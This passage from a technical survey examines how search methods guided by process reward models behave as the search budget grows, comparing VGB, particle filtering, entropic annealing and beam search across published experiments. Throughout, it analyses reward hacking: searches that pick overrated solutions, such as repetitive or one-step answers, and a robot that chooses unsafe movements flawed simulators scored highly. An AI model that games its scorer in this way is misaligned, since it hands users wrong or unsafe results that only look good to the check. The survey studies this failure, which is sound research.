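Small scoring errors can also add up when a search samples one step at a time and deletes nothing. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the policy generates the letters *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates prefixes ending in *a* by 10%. A sampler that picks each letter in proportion to the policy's probability times the score then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This barely matters for a short string, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution (the share of probability in the wrong place) grows to about 19% after 100 letters, 55% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. Every string is still valid, so the error reduces variety without reducing accuracy.

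A scorer might also lag one step behind, so that a prefix's score reflects every step except the latest. Such a score is useless for choosing the next step. It does show whether that choice was a mistake one step later, but only a sampler that can backtrack can use this information.

The VGB sampler moves at random through the tree of possible prefixes. From any prefix, it can add a step or delete the last one. It weights adding a step by the policy's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix, and it weights deleting by the score of the current prefix.

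Suppose the current prefix scores 0.60 and has two possible next steps, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the resulting longer prefixes score 0.10 and 0.20, the weights for adding those steps are 0.07 and 0.06, and VGB deletes the last step of the current prefix 82% of the time. If they score 0.70 and 0.60, it deletes that step only 47% of the time. An overrated prefix therefore tends to lose its last step as soon as its continuations score badly.

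In VGB, scoring errors on unfinished solutions cancel out in the long run. If the PRM doubles the score of a prefix, VGB doubles both the weight on entering that prefix and the weight on backtracking from it. How often VGB visits a finished solution, relative to other finished solutions, depends only on the policy's probability for it and its final score.

The main guarantee assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact value and that VGB can check finished solutions perfectly. The number of moves it needs then grows roughly as

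H² · (1 + ε)⁴

where H is the number of steps in a solution. After that many moves, any finished solution it returns comes from almost the same distribution as the policy's own correct solutions. Longer solutions take more moves but do not make the result less accurate. The price is a lot of wandering, since VGB goes back about half the time even when the scorer is exact. It is also often at an unfinished prefix when the moves run out and has to start again, which raises the total cost to about H³.

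The assumptions exclude the most serious scoring errors. A wrong step with a score of 0.90 and a true value of 0.01 is off by a factor of 90, and 90⁴ is about 66 million. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small average error on the policy's ordinary samples isn't enough for any method, because the solutions the method is searching for may begin with prefixes the policy rarely generates. For most mathematics problems, nobody has a perfect check of the final answer during the search.

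Without a perfect check, VGB has a weaker guarantee: for most of the target solutions, the probability of returning each one can fall only a limited factor below its intended value. With ten steps, scores within a factor of two on average, and 10% of solutions exempted, the guaranteed probability may be 19,200 times lower than intended. This is a worst-case bound, but it provides little assurance in practice.

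The experiments used small tasks. On strings of balanced brackets, no tested baseline beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the intended distribution of test-case lengths better than stepwise sampling did, but the two methods produced about the same object types and number of distinct cases. The practical version of VGB stops at the first finished solution, which can bias the results, and it usually takes more computation than its competitors. The experiments did not include mathematics problems with a PRM.

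### Particle filtering

Particle filtering selects at every step, as beam search does, but it replaces the fixed cutoff with random draws. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, use it as follows:

1. The policy adds one step to each of N prefixes, which are called particles.
2. The PRM scores the new prefixes.
3. The search draws N prefixes from this set with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to e^score.

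The same prefix can be drawn several times, and each copy then gets its own continuation. Low-scoring prefixes are less likely to be drawn but are not excluded. Puri and colleagues argue that drawing prefixes this way makes the search less sensitive to scoring errors, because the highest-scoring solution depends more on such errors than a typical high-scoring solution does.

The comparison used a budget of 64 solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. DVTS is a form of beam search that runs several separate subtrees so that one line of reasoning can't fill the whole beam. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

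| Policy model | Single solution | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The advantage over DVTS is large for the Llama models and small for the Qwen models. On AIME 2024, it amounts to one or two of the 30 problems. Puri and colleagues did not run ordinary beam search, because earlier work had found DVTS better at budgets above 16. The results therefore support particle filtering as a method but don't measure how much random selection alone contributes.

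Random selection also discards prefixes by chance. If 16 prefixes have equal scores, each has a 36% chance of not being drawn, so about a third of the distinct prefixes disappear at every step. These losses are permanent, as in beam search.

### Overconfident scores and the entropic variant

If one prefix scores much higher than the rest, nearly all the draws go to it, and particle filtering becomes almost as narrow as a search that keeps only the best prefix. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on this collapse in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They cut off solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems after 1,000 tokens and compared the PRM's scores with the success rates of rollouts from the same points. The scores were consistently too high. A PRM should give early prefixes similar and cautious scores, since the first few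 steps reveal little about the answer.

They measure collapse with the effective sample size

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the probability of drawing prefix i. This equals N if all the probabilities are the same and 1 if a single prefix gets every draw.

How easily a search collapses depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights e^score differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and the ESS can never fall below 79% of N. A collapse requires a wider scale, such as the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)], which makes the weight of each prefix equal to its odds. In the following example with four prefixes, the ESS on that scale is only 1.3.

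| PRM score | Odds | Share of draws | Share after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 88% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1% | 11% |

The last column shows the remedy, entropic annealing, at the start of a search. Before the draw, it divides every score by a temperature of

(N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The closer the search is to collapse, the higher the temperature and the more even the draws. In the example, the temperature is 3.1. Giannone and colleagues use annealing only in the first half of the search and only when the ESS is at most half of N. Under these conditions the temperature is never below 1, so annealing never makes the draws less even.

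Systematic resampling avoids the needless losses of ordinary particle filtering by spacing the draws evenly instead of making them independently. A prefix expected to get 1.96 copies always gets one or two, and if all prefixes have equal scores, every one survives.

On 128 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entropic variant solved 66.4%, compared with 60.2% for ordinary particle filtering and 62.5% for beam search. Its lead over particle filtering was eight problems, but just one with the 7-billion-parameter version of the policy. Some differences on the AIME tests were larger. The next table averages accuracy over budgets from 2 to 32 particles, giving more weight to either the large or the small budgets.

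| Policy and test | Large budgets, ordinary | Large budgets, entropic | Small budgets, ordinary | Small budgets, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 11.2% | 17.1% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 26.1% | 26.2% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 10.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 28.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |

The variant's average gain is larger when large budgets get more weight, both in all four rows and in four further comparisons with Qwen3 models. This is evidence against Giannone and colleagues' conclusion that the variant helps most at small budgets. On AIME 2024, ordinary particle filtering did better than the variant at small budgets with both policies. This may be because a search with two or four particles has little variety to preserve.

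The scores recorded during the search support this explanation. With Qwen3-1.7B on the AIME tests, the entropic variant had lower average step scores than ordinary particle filtering for the first 50 to 60 steps and higher ones later. It also produced more long solutions, whereas ordinary particle filtering settled on short ones.

Look-ahead modulation, an optional addition, has the policy generate one more step for each prefix and multiplies the prefix's weight by the PRM's score for that step. The search then discards the step. This raised average AIME accuracy by another 0.6 to 2.2 points with the Qwen3 models, but it requires generating more text.

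Annealing makes the draws more even but doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong prefix that the PRM scores above a correct one still gets more draws. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can soften overconfidence but can't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong.

### When step-level guidance provably helps

These experiments don't show how many particles a search needs as solutions get longer, but Zhu and Lu (2026) prove bounds on this number in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. The bounds depend on the scorer's Bellman error, which compares the score of a prefix with the average score of the policy's possible next steps and is zero for an exact value function. If a prefix scores 0.66 and its next steps average 0.60, the ratio is 1.1 and the error ε is 0.1.

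For solutions with T steps, particle filtering comes within a distance δ of the target distribution if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

where L is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. With a fixed ε, this number grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total cost grows only as T². Zhu and Lu also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case when ε is fixed. Step-level guidance is therefore sure to help with long solutions only if the scorer becomes more consistent as they get longer.

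The bound is far larger than practical particle counts. For T = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, it requires 3,200 particles with a perfectly consistent scorer, about 5,500 with ε = 0.01 and about 550,000 with ε = 0.1. Puri and colleagues got good results with 64. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so it is a better guide to how the required number of particles grows than to how many to use.

VGB's guarantee allows a constant error at any length, but it requires every score to be close to the true value. The Bellman error compares only neighbouring steps, so ε has to shrink as solutions get longer to keep small inconsistencies from compounding. A 10% inconsistency in the same direction at each of 50 steps compounds to a factor of 117.

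Consistent scores can also be wrong. The target distribution in Zhu and Lu's analysis weights each finished solution by the scorer's final score. If a PRM gives 0.95 to a wrong step and to everything that follows from it, the Bellman error is zero, and the search would reproduce the PRM's mistake accurately and efficiently. The theory limits the harm from inconsistent scores, but not from the undeserved high scores that cause reward hacking.

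### Pruning by the policy's own likelihood

Another way to stop the reward model's errors from compounding is to prune without it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by how likely the policy is to write them. The reward model scores only the finished solutions in the last beam. Like other stepwise searches, this one could save a lot over best-of-N, because it has to find only one right token at a time.

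Pruning by likelihood also introduces errors. The search in this analysis can't read the policy's probabilities directly, so it estimates them by sampling N next tokens from each prefix and counting how often each appears. A token with a true probability of one in a million that appears once in 100 samples gets an estimate of 1%. When there are very many rare tokens, some will appear in the samples, and their inflated estimates can push the correct prefix out of the beam. The same selection effect favours overrated solutions in best-of-N, but here it occurs without a reward model.

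He and colleagues construct a case in which the policy writes the right token with probability 1/C, and beam search loses the correct solution at least half the time if it draws at most C²/16 samples per prefix. For C = 50, this limit is 156 samples. The case requires far more than C⁴ possible tokens, which is over 6 million for C = 50 and more than real vocabularies contain. It is more realistic if each "token" stands for a whole reasoning step. Before ranking the prefixes, their proposed fix discards tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold. The number of samples needed then grows almost in proportion to C instead of C².

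This result requires the correct prefix to be more probable than every other prefix of the same length, by a factor that grows with the length. This includes prefixes that differ from the correct one only in the last token, so the correct token must always be the policy's most probable choice. Always choosing the most probable token would therefore solve the problem without search.

He et al. call the condition necessary, but they prove this only for a constructed case with a beam width of one. A weaker condition might be enough for wider beams. In practice, correct solutions are often not the most probable ones, which may be why accuracy stayed flat or fell when Dalal et al. widened a beam that ranked text by perplexity.

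## What happens to accuracy as the search budget grows

The mechanisms described so far can all make extra search useless or harmful, but the budget at which this happens has to be measured for each policy and scorer. The measured curves differ widely. In one early OpenAI experiment, accuracy peaked at 400 solutions per problem, while in another it was still rising at 1,860.

### Two early curves

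Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and used it to test best-of-N with a learned scorer. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model of the same size, the verifier, learned to predict after every token whether the solution would reach the right answer. It therefore estimated the value of each prefix, as a PRM trained on rollouts does, but the search used only its score for the finished solution.

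Accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that large pools contain solutions that fool the verifier. Their paper doesn't plot the verifier's scores, but adding solutions to a pool can't lower its top score, so the decline in accuracy is overoptimization as defined earlier.

Voting reduced the dependence on the top score. Letting the three to five highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. Voting can keep a misleading solution that ranks first from deciding the answer, but it would also help if the scores contained only ordinary noise. A large policy with a small verifier also did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier relies on fairly coarse features, which a wrong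 solution can also have.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a PRM trained on their PRM800K dataset to choose among solutions to 500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem, reaching 78% at 1,860, the largest number tested. The policy, scorer and problems all differed from those in the 2021 study, so the contrast doesn't show that step labels prevent a decline. Accuracy may also start to fall beyond 1,860 solutions.

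When Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on the same PRM800K labels for use with a different policy, PaLM 2, even best-of-N easily exploited it. A search budget that is safe for one pairing of policy and PRM can therefore be too large for another, even when both PRMs learned from the same data.

### PaLM 2 at budgets from 4 to 256

For their main experiments, Snell and colleagues used the PRM they had trained on PaLM 2's own rollouts. They tested it on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 generations. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind.

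Beam search can fall behind best-of-N without becoming less accurate itself. An actual decline appeared only when the problems were sorted by difficulty into five equal groups, based on how often PaLM 2 solves each problem, as estimated from 2,048 attempts.

| Difficulty group | Beam search | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy falls as the budget grows | No such decline |
| 3 and 4 | Consistently ahead of best-of-N | Behind beam search |
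| 5 (hardest) | Hardly any progress | Hardly any progress |

Each group has about 100 problems, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 4 points. A small decline in one group could be chance, but accuracy fell in both easy groups.

Snell and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the PRM can help at each difficulty level. On easy problems, the PRM's judgements are already mostly right, so further optimization mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it rewards. On harder problems, the policy rarely finds a correct solution unaided, and the PRM's guidance makes one more likely. They also found solutions that look like exploits, some ending in repetitive steps with little content and others consisting of only one or two steps.

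Because the comparison by difficulty used M = 4, the search kept the top quarter of its candidates at every budget. A larger budget can still expose it to more rare errors. Suppose 1% of the first steps the policy writes are ones the PRM overrates. The chance that at least one candidate starts with such a step is 4% with 4 candidates and 92% with 256. If one such step survives the first round and the PRM ranks all its continuations in the top quarter, the search keeps 4 prefixes that begin with it after the second round, 16 after the third and 64 after the fourth, which is the entire beam at a budget of 256.

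Less variety among the solutions could also lower accuracy on easy problems, because both methods end with a weighted vote. Suppose the policy solves a problem 70% of the time and all its wrong solutions agree. An unweighted majority vote among 16 independent solutions is right about 95% of the time. If all 16 solutions share a first step that decides the answer, the vote is only as reliable as the PRM's choice of that step. The accuracy curves don't distinguish this effect from exploitation of the PRM. The repetitive and very short solutions are evidence of exploitation, but Snell and colleagues don't report how common they were.

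Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this both to the compute spent looking ahead and to stronger exploitation of the PRM. With k = 3 and a budget of 256, lookahead search considers 64 candidates, so also comparing it with ordinary beam search at a budget of 64 would help separate the two explanations. If it does worse than that smaller search, looking ahead must itself be harmful, because the extra compute alone would not explain the gap.

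Choosing the search method by problem difficulty nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the budget, for example 16 generations instead of 64. That budget excludes the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each problem's difficulty, eight times the largest search budget. When the PRM's average score replaced the answer key as the measure of difficulty, some of the advantage disappeared at large budgets.

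### Coverage on MATH

Yu and colleagues measured coverage instead of the accuracy of a chosen answer. On GSM8K, PRM search lost its lead of more than 20 points by the time it reached 16 finished solutions. On MATH, it fell much further behind. The next table shows the difference in coverage between beam search and independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath-7B. The value model is trained on final answers to estimate the value of a prefix.

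| MATH level | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

As on GSM8K, these comparisons match the number of finished solutions, but beam search generates about eight times as much text. Matching computation instead would make the deficits at 32 solutions larger. It would also make the early lead less impressive, since a single search path takes as much computation as eight independent attempts, although choosing among those eight would still require a selection method.

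The results seem to contradict those for PaLM 2, where search helped most on fairly hard problems. Much of the conflict may come from using coverage as the measure, which counts a problem as solved if even one of 32 solutions is correct, whether or not any practical method would pick it out. Coverage also suffers when a search produces 32 versions of the same idea.

Beam search can have lower coverage than independent sampling but higher accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time. Among 32 independent solutions, at least one is correct 81% of the time, but only 1.6 are correct on average. If the PRM picks a correct solution in 40% of the pools that contain one, sampling is right 32% of the time. A beam search that commits to one approach might produce 32 correct solutions 40% of the time and none otherwise. Its coverage and accuracy would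 then both be 40%, which is 41 points below sampling's coverage but 8 points above sampling's accuracy.

Two further experiments test selection more directly. In the first, Yu and colleagues checked whether the scorer kept at least one viable step in the first round, with up to 256 candidate steps. Success kept rising with the number of candidates when an oracle did the scoring, but rose only slightly, levelled off or fell with the value model or the PRM. In the second, they kept eight paths per round and increased the number of candidates. Coverage on MATH did not improve and in some cases fell. Keeping the same number of paths from more candidates makes selection stricter, and the earlier analysis predicts the most harm under strict selection.

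They based their finding that selection causes most failures on searches guided by the value model. In 77% to 89% of those failures, the search discarded every viable prefix in some round. They didn't run this analysis for the PRM, but expected similar results.

This percentage probably overstates the share of failures caused by the scorer. On MATH, a prefix counts as viable if any of 16 rollouts succeeds, and each round had 64 candidates, which makes 1,024 rollouts per round. If every rollout succeeded with probability 0.3%, a round would have at least one viable candidate 95% of the time. Discarding that candidate would count as a selection failure, even though it was no better than the others and the search was unlikely to solve the problem.

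Yu and colleagues conclude that search at large budgets does worse on unfamiliar problems. They retrained the models without one difficulty level and tested them on that level. For the value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grew by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 points on level 5. For the PRM, it grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, or two or three problems per level, which is weak evidence that unfamiliar difficulty levels worsen PRM search at large budgets.

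### Difficulty, sample count and variety

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separately examined question difficulty, the number of samples and the variety of the candidates. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 with an ORM and a PRM from Skywork.

With 32 solutions per question, best-of-N did worse than a majority vote on easy questions and better on hard ones. Monte Carlo tree search showed much the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models can impair reasoning on simple problems.

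Sorting the questions by how often the policy solved them makes this result hard to avoid. A question counted as easiest if the policy solved it in more than 8 of 10 attempts and as hardest if it succeeded at most once. A majority vote is nearly always right on the easiest questions and nearly always wrong on the hardest. Suppose a scorer picks a correct solution 97% of the time when 90% of the solutions are correct, and 30% of the time when 10% are. It beats a random choice in both cases, yet it loses to the vote by about 3 points on the easy questions and wins by up to 30 on the hard ones. Voting on easy questions is still sensible, but the result doesn't show that the PRM is bad at judging solutions to them.

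As the number of samples grew, coverage kept rising while accuracy levelled off early, which is decoupling but not overoptimization. Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer changed from right to wrong more often as the pool grew, especially with the reward models. Since overall accuracy levelled off, roughly as many choices must have changed from wrong to right.

They also looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution for each question and found that its answer usually appeared fewer than five times in the whole pool. They infer that reward models fail on rare responses because their training data contains few like them. That would fit the earlier example in which unfamiliar wrong candidates dominate the top scores, but the count should be compared with a baseline. If a pool has 16 wrong solutions, five with the same answer and 11 with answers that each appear once, picking a wrong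 solution at random would give a rare answer 69% of the time.

The temperature experiment is better evidence. Temperature controls how often the policy picks less probable words. As it rose, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while coverage and majority-vote accuracy stayed about the same up to a temperature of 0.9. The pools were about as likely as before to contain a correct solution, so the reward models must have become worse at choosing one. Tree search also worked best at a moderate width of five continuations per prefix.

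CRISP adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and generates new solutions from the early steps of the highest-scoring groups. Using Qwen2.5-3B and the PRM, it solved 76% of the MATH problems, compared with 73% for beam search and 61% for best-of-N. Grouping by answer protects against a single overrated solution but not against a wrong answer that many solutions share.

### Where search keeps gaining

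With some PRMs, accuracy kept rising up to the largest budget tested. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On MATH-500, search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew, and it generally beat best-of-N. With the *Math-Shepherd* and RLHFlow PRMs, search stayed poor, and with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than a majority vote. The result of Song and colleagues' comparison of beam search and best-of-N, described earlier, also depended on the PRM.

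Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to PRMs that scored text unlike their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs were trained on solutions by Qwen models, yet they guided Llama-3.1-8B well. Accuracy after search also rose with a PRM's ability to find errors on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues had found no such relation for best-of-8, where their three PRMs differed by only 1 point. Finding errors plausibly matters more in beam search, which relies on the scores of unfinished solutions.

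The results also depended on the size of the policy, with search beating best-of-N for small policies and losing to it for large ones. For policies with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, as with PaLM 2. For policies with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues define difficulty by fixed solve rates because dividing the problems into fifths can be misleading with a strong policy. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of the MATH-500 problems in more than 80% of its attempts, so even some of its "hard" fifths would be easy.

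They also found that, at the same nominal budget, searches with one RLHFlow PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the other. The PRM that favoured longer text was trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 in the other's training data. Counting the budget in full solutions hides this difference.

One of their examples shows how favouring short solutions may lead to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the PRM trained on shorter solutions took 220, multiplied it by 3 and returned 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The search with the other PRM wrote almost three times as much text, tried several numbers and found the correct answer, 2,220. The final step scored 0.81 in both searches.

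The method of choosing the final answer affected accuracy with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM but not with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With the Skywork PRM, taking the solution with the highest last-step score gave 84.4% accuracy, while a weighted vote gave 87.0% and a plain majority vote 86.8%. With the Qwen PRM, all three gave 87.6%. Choosing the Skywork PRM's top-scoring solution was therefore less accurate than ignoring its scores and taking a majority vote, even though the PRM had been useful during the search.

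Increasing the budget beyond 256 had mixed results for Llama-3.2-1B, the only policy tested. At a budget of 512, its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 16.7% to 10.0% on AIME 2024. The AIME drop is from five solved problems to three, so it could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues' beam search solved 73% of the MATH problems with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 61% for best-of-N with a PRM. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only 56%, compared with 62% for best-of-N. Liu and colleagues, however, found search better for that Llama model, apparently with the same Skywork PRM. The prompts or other settings must have differed, because the model's accuracy with a single solution was 38% in one study and 49.8% in the other. Such differences make it risky to infer a general ranking of search methods from one implementation.

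A results page from OpenReasoner, the project behind the open-source OpenR framework, reports nearly the reverse of the PaLM 2 pattern. Best-of-N was better at budgets below 16, but beam search caught up at higher budgets and overtook it above 32 when answers were selected by the PRM's last-step score. The page gives no error bars, but the results are further evidence that beam search doesn't always lose its advantage as the budget grows.

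In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed flat between 6 and 20 candidates per step. Dalal and colleagues got their best PRM results at the largest width they tested. These results rule out the claim that PRM-guided search generally gets worse within the range of budgets researchers commonly test, but accuracy could still decline at larger budgets.

### Score and accuracy on the same plot

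Testing for decoupling requires plotting both the score and accuracy against the search budget. The main results of Cobbe, Snell, Yu, Li, Liu and their colleagues show only accuracy or coverage. The missing score curve matters little for best-of-N, because adding samples to the pool can't lower its top score. But in a beam search that ends with a vote, the score may not rise with the budget, so a drop in accuracy could come from less varied candidates rather than from candidates with higher but undeserved scores.

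The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model recorded both curves, but for best-of-N on written instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides another direct measurement, for robots. The policy was a frozen vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces short sequences of movements. At each decision it proposed up to 75 sequences, a simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress, and the simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

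The robot chose again every five control steps, for up to 200 steps. An episode could therefore include 40 rounds of selection, so the method is closer to a stepwise search than the term "best-of-N" suggests.

Khattar and colleagues put errors into the simulator used for scoring. One version added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. Two others made the robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly. An accurate simulator then rescored the chosen movements.

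In a frying-pan task, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, but the accurate reward for the same movements fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The robot almost never completed the task with any number of candidates, so its success rate had little room to fall. It succeeded every time when the accurate simulator scored the candidates.

Across all 60 tasks, extra candidates still helped a little. The table compares one candidate with 75, averaged over the three kinds of simulator error.

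| Measure | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, flawed simulators | 75 candidates, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The declines come from tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they show the effect, and some of these tasks had very few episodes. On a task where the robot had to hand over a can of soda, the completion rate fell from 50% (five of ten episodes) to 10% (one episode). In a group of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 41 of 50 episodes with 30 candidates to 35 with 75 candidates, a difference that could be due to chance.

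A more controlled test reused the same situations and saved candidates. The robot chose the candidate with the best progress score among those predicted to be safe, first from 5 candidates and then from all 75. It chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe in 95 decisions with the smaller pool and 161 with the larger one. Only the pool size changed, so this is direct evidence that a larger search finds more overrated candidates. The larger pool also provided good movements, which this count doesn't include.

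Choosing at random but favoring high scores, as in soft best-of-N, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulated arm responded too strongly. No single setting worked best for every kind of error. The experiment shows that decoupling can occur under repeated selection with a frozen policy, but not how often a learned PRM makes comparable mistakes, because the researchers built the errors into a physics simulator.

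### Policies that reason at length

Developers now train some policies, such as DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, in which the model often checks and revises its own work. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and similar projects identified reward hacking as a problem during training and used rule-based rewards to address it. This is weaker evidence about search, where the policy can't adapt to the scorer.

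Long reasoning could either help or hurt search. If the policy can correct its mistakes, keeping an overrated step does less damage. But those corrections also make rollouts from wrong steps more likely to reach the right answer, so a PRM trained on rollouts is likely to penalize those steps even less.

Liu and colleagues combined search with two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 92.4% to 95.2% on MATH-500 and from 63.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 (19 to 25 problems), so PRM-guided search can still help such a policy. However, these figures come from the best strategy for the policy, and a single result can't show whether accuracy would keep rising with a larger budget.

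PRMs that write out their checks might be harder to exploit, since a written check can expose an error that a single score would miss. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) trains such a PRM from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each step, the PRM writes a rationale and then a verdict of valid or invalid. It also receives the correct final answer, so it is suited to grading finished work but not to guiding a search when the answer is unknown. If a similar PRM guided a search without the answer, its two verdicts would leave many prefixes tied, and the search would need another way to choose among them.

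### The results side by side

The studies differ in what they count as the budget, so the ranges in this table aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Policy and scorer | Budget range | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3 (6B) with a verifier of the same size | Up to 3,200 solutions | Accuracy of best-of-N on GSM8K | Rises up to 400, then falls |
| OpenAI's PRM800K experiment | GPT-4 solutions with a PRM trained on human labels | Up to 1,860 solutions | Accuracy of best-of-N on MATH | Still rising at the largest budget |
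| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2 with a PRM trained on its rollouts | 4–256 generations | Accuracy on MATH | Beam search leads at small budgets and is often behind best-of-N at large ones; it declines on easy problems |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B with PRMs and value models | 1–32 finished solutions, with eight candidates per path | Coverage on GSM8K and MATH | Search leads at 1; at 32, PRM search is about 5 points behind on GSM8K and up to 44 on MATH levels |
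| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with an ORM and a PRM | 32 solutions or rollouts in the difficulty tests | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Levels off as coverage rises; worse than voting on easy questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Policies of 0.5B–72B with PRMs of 1.5B–72B | 4–256 in most tests | Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | Search keeps gaining on MATH-500 with Skywork and Qwen PRMs, but stays poor with two other families |
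| OpenReasoner | OpenR's search methods with a PRM | From below 16 to above 32 | Test accuracy | Beam search starts behind best-of-N, then matches or overtakes it |
| Khattar and colleagues | A robot policy with deliberately flawed simulators | 1–75 candidates per decision | Predicted reward, accurate reward and safe completion | A slight gain overall, with declines in selected tasks |
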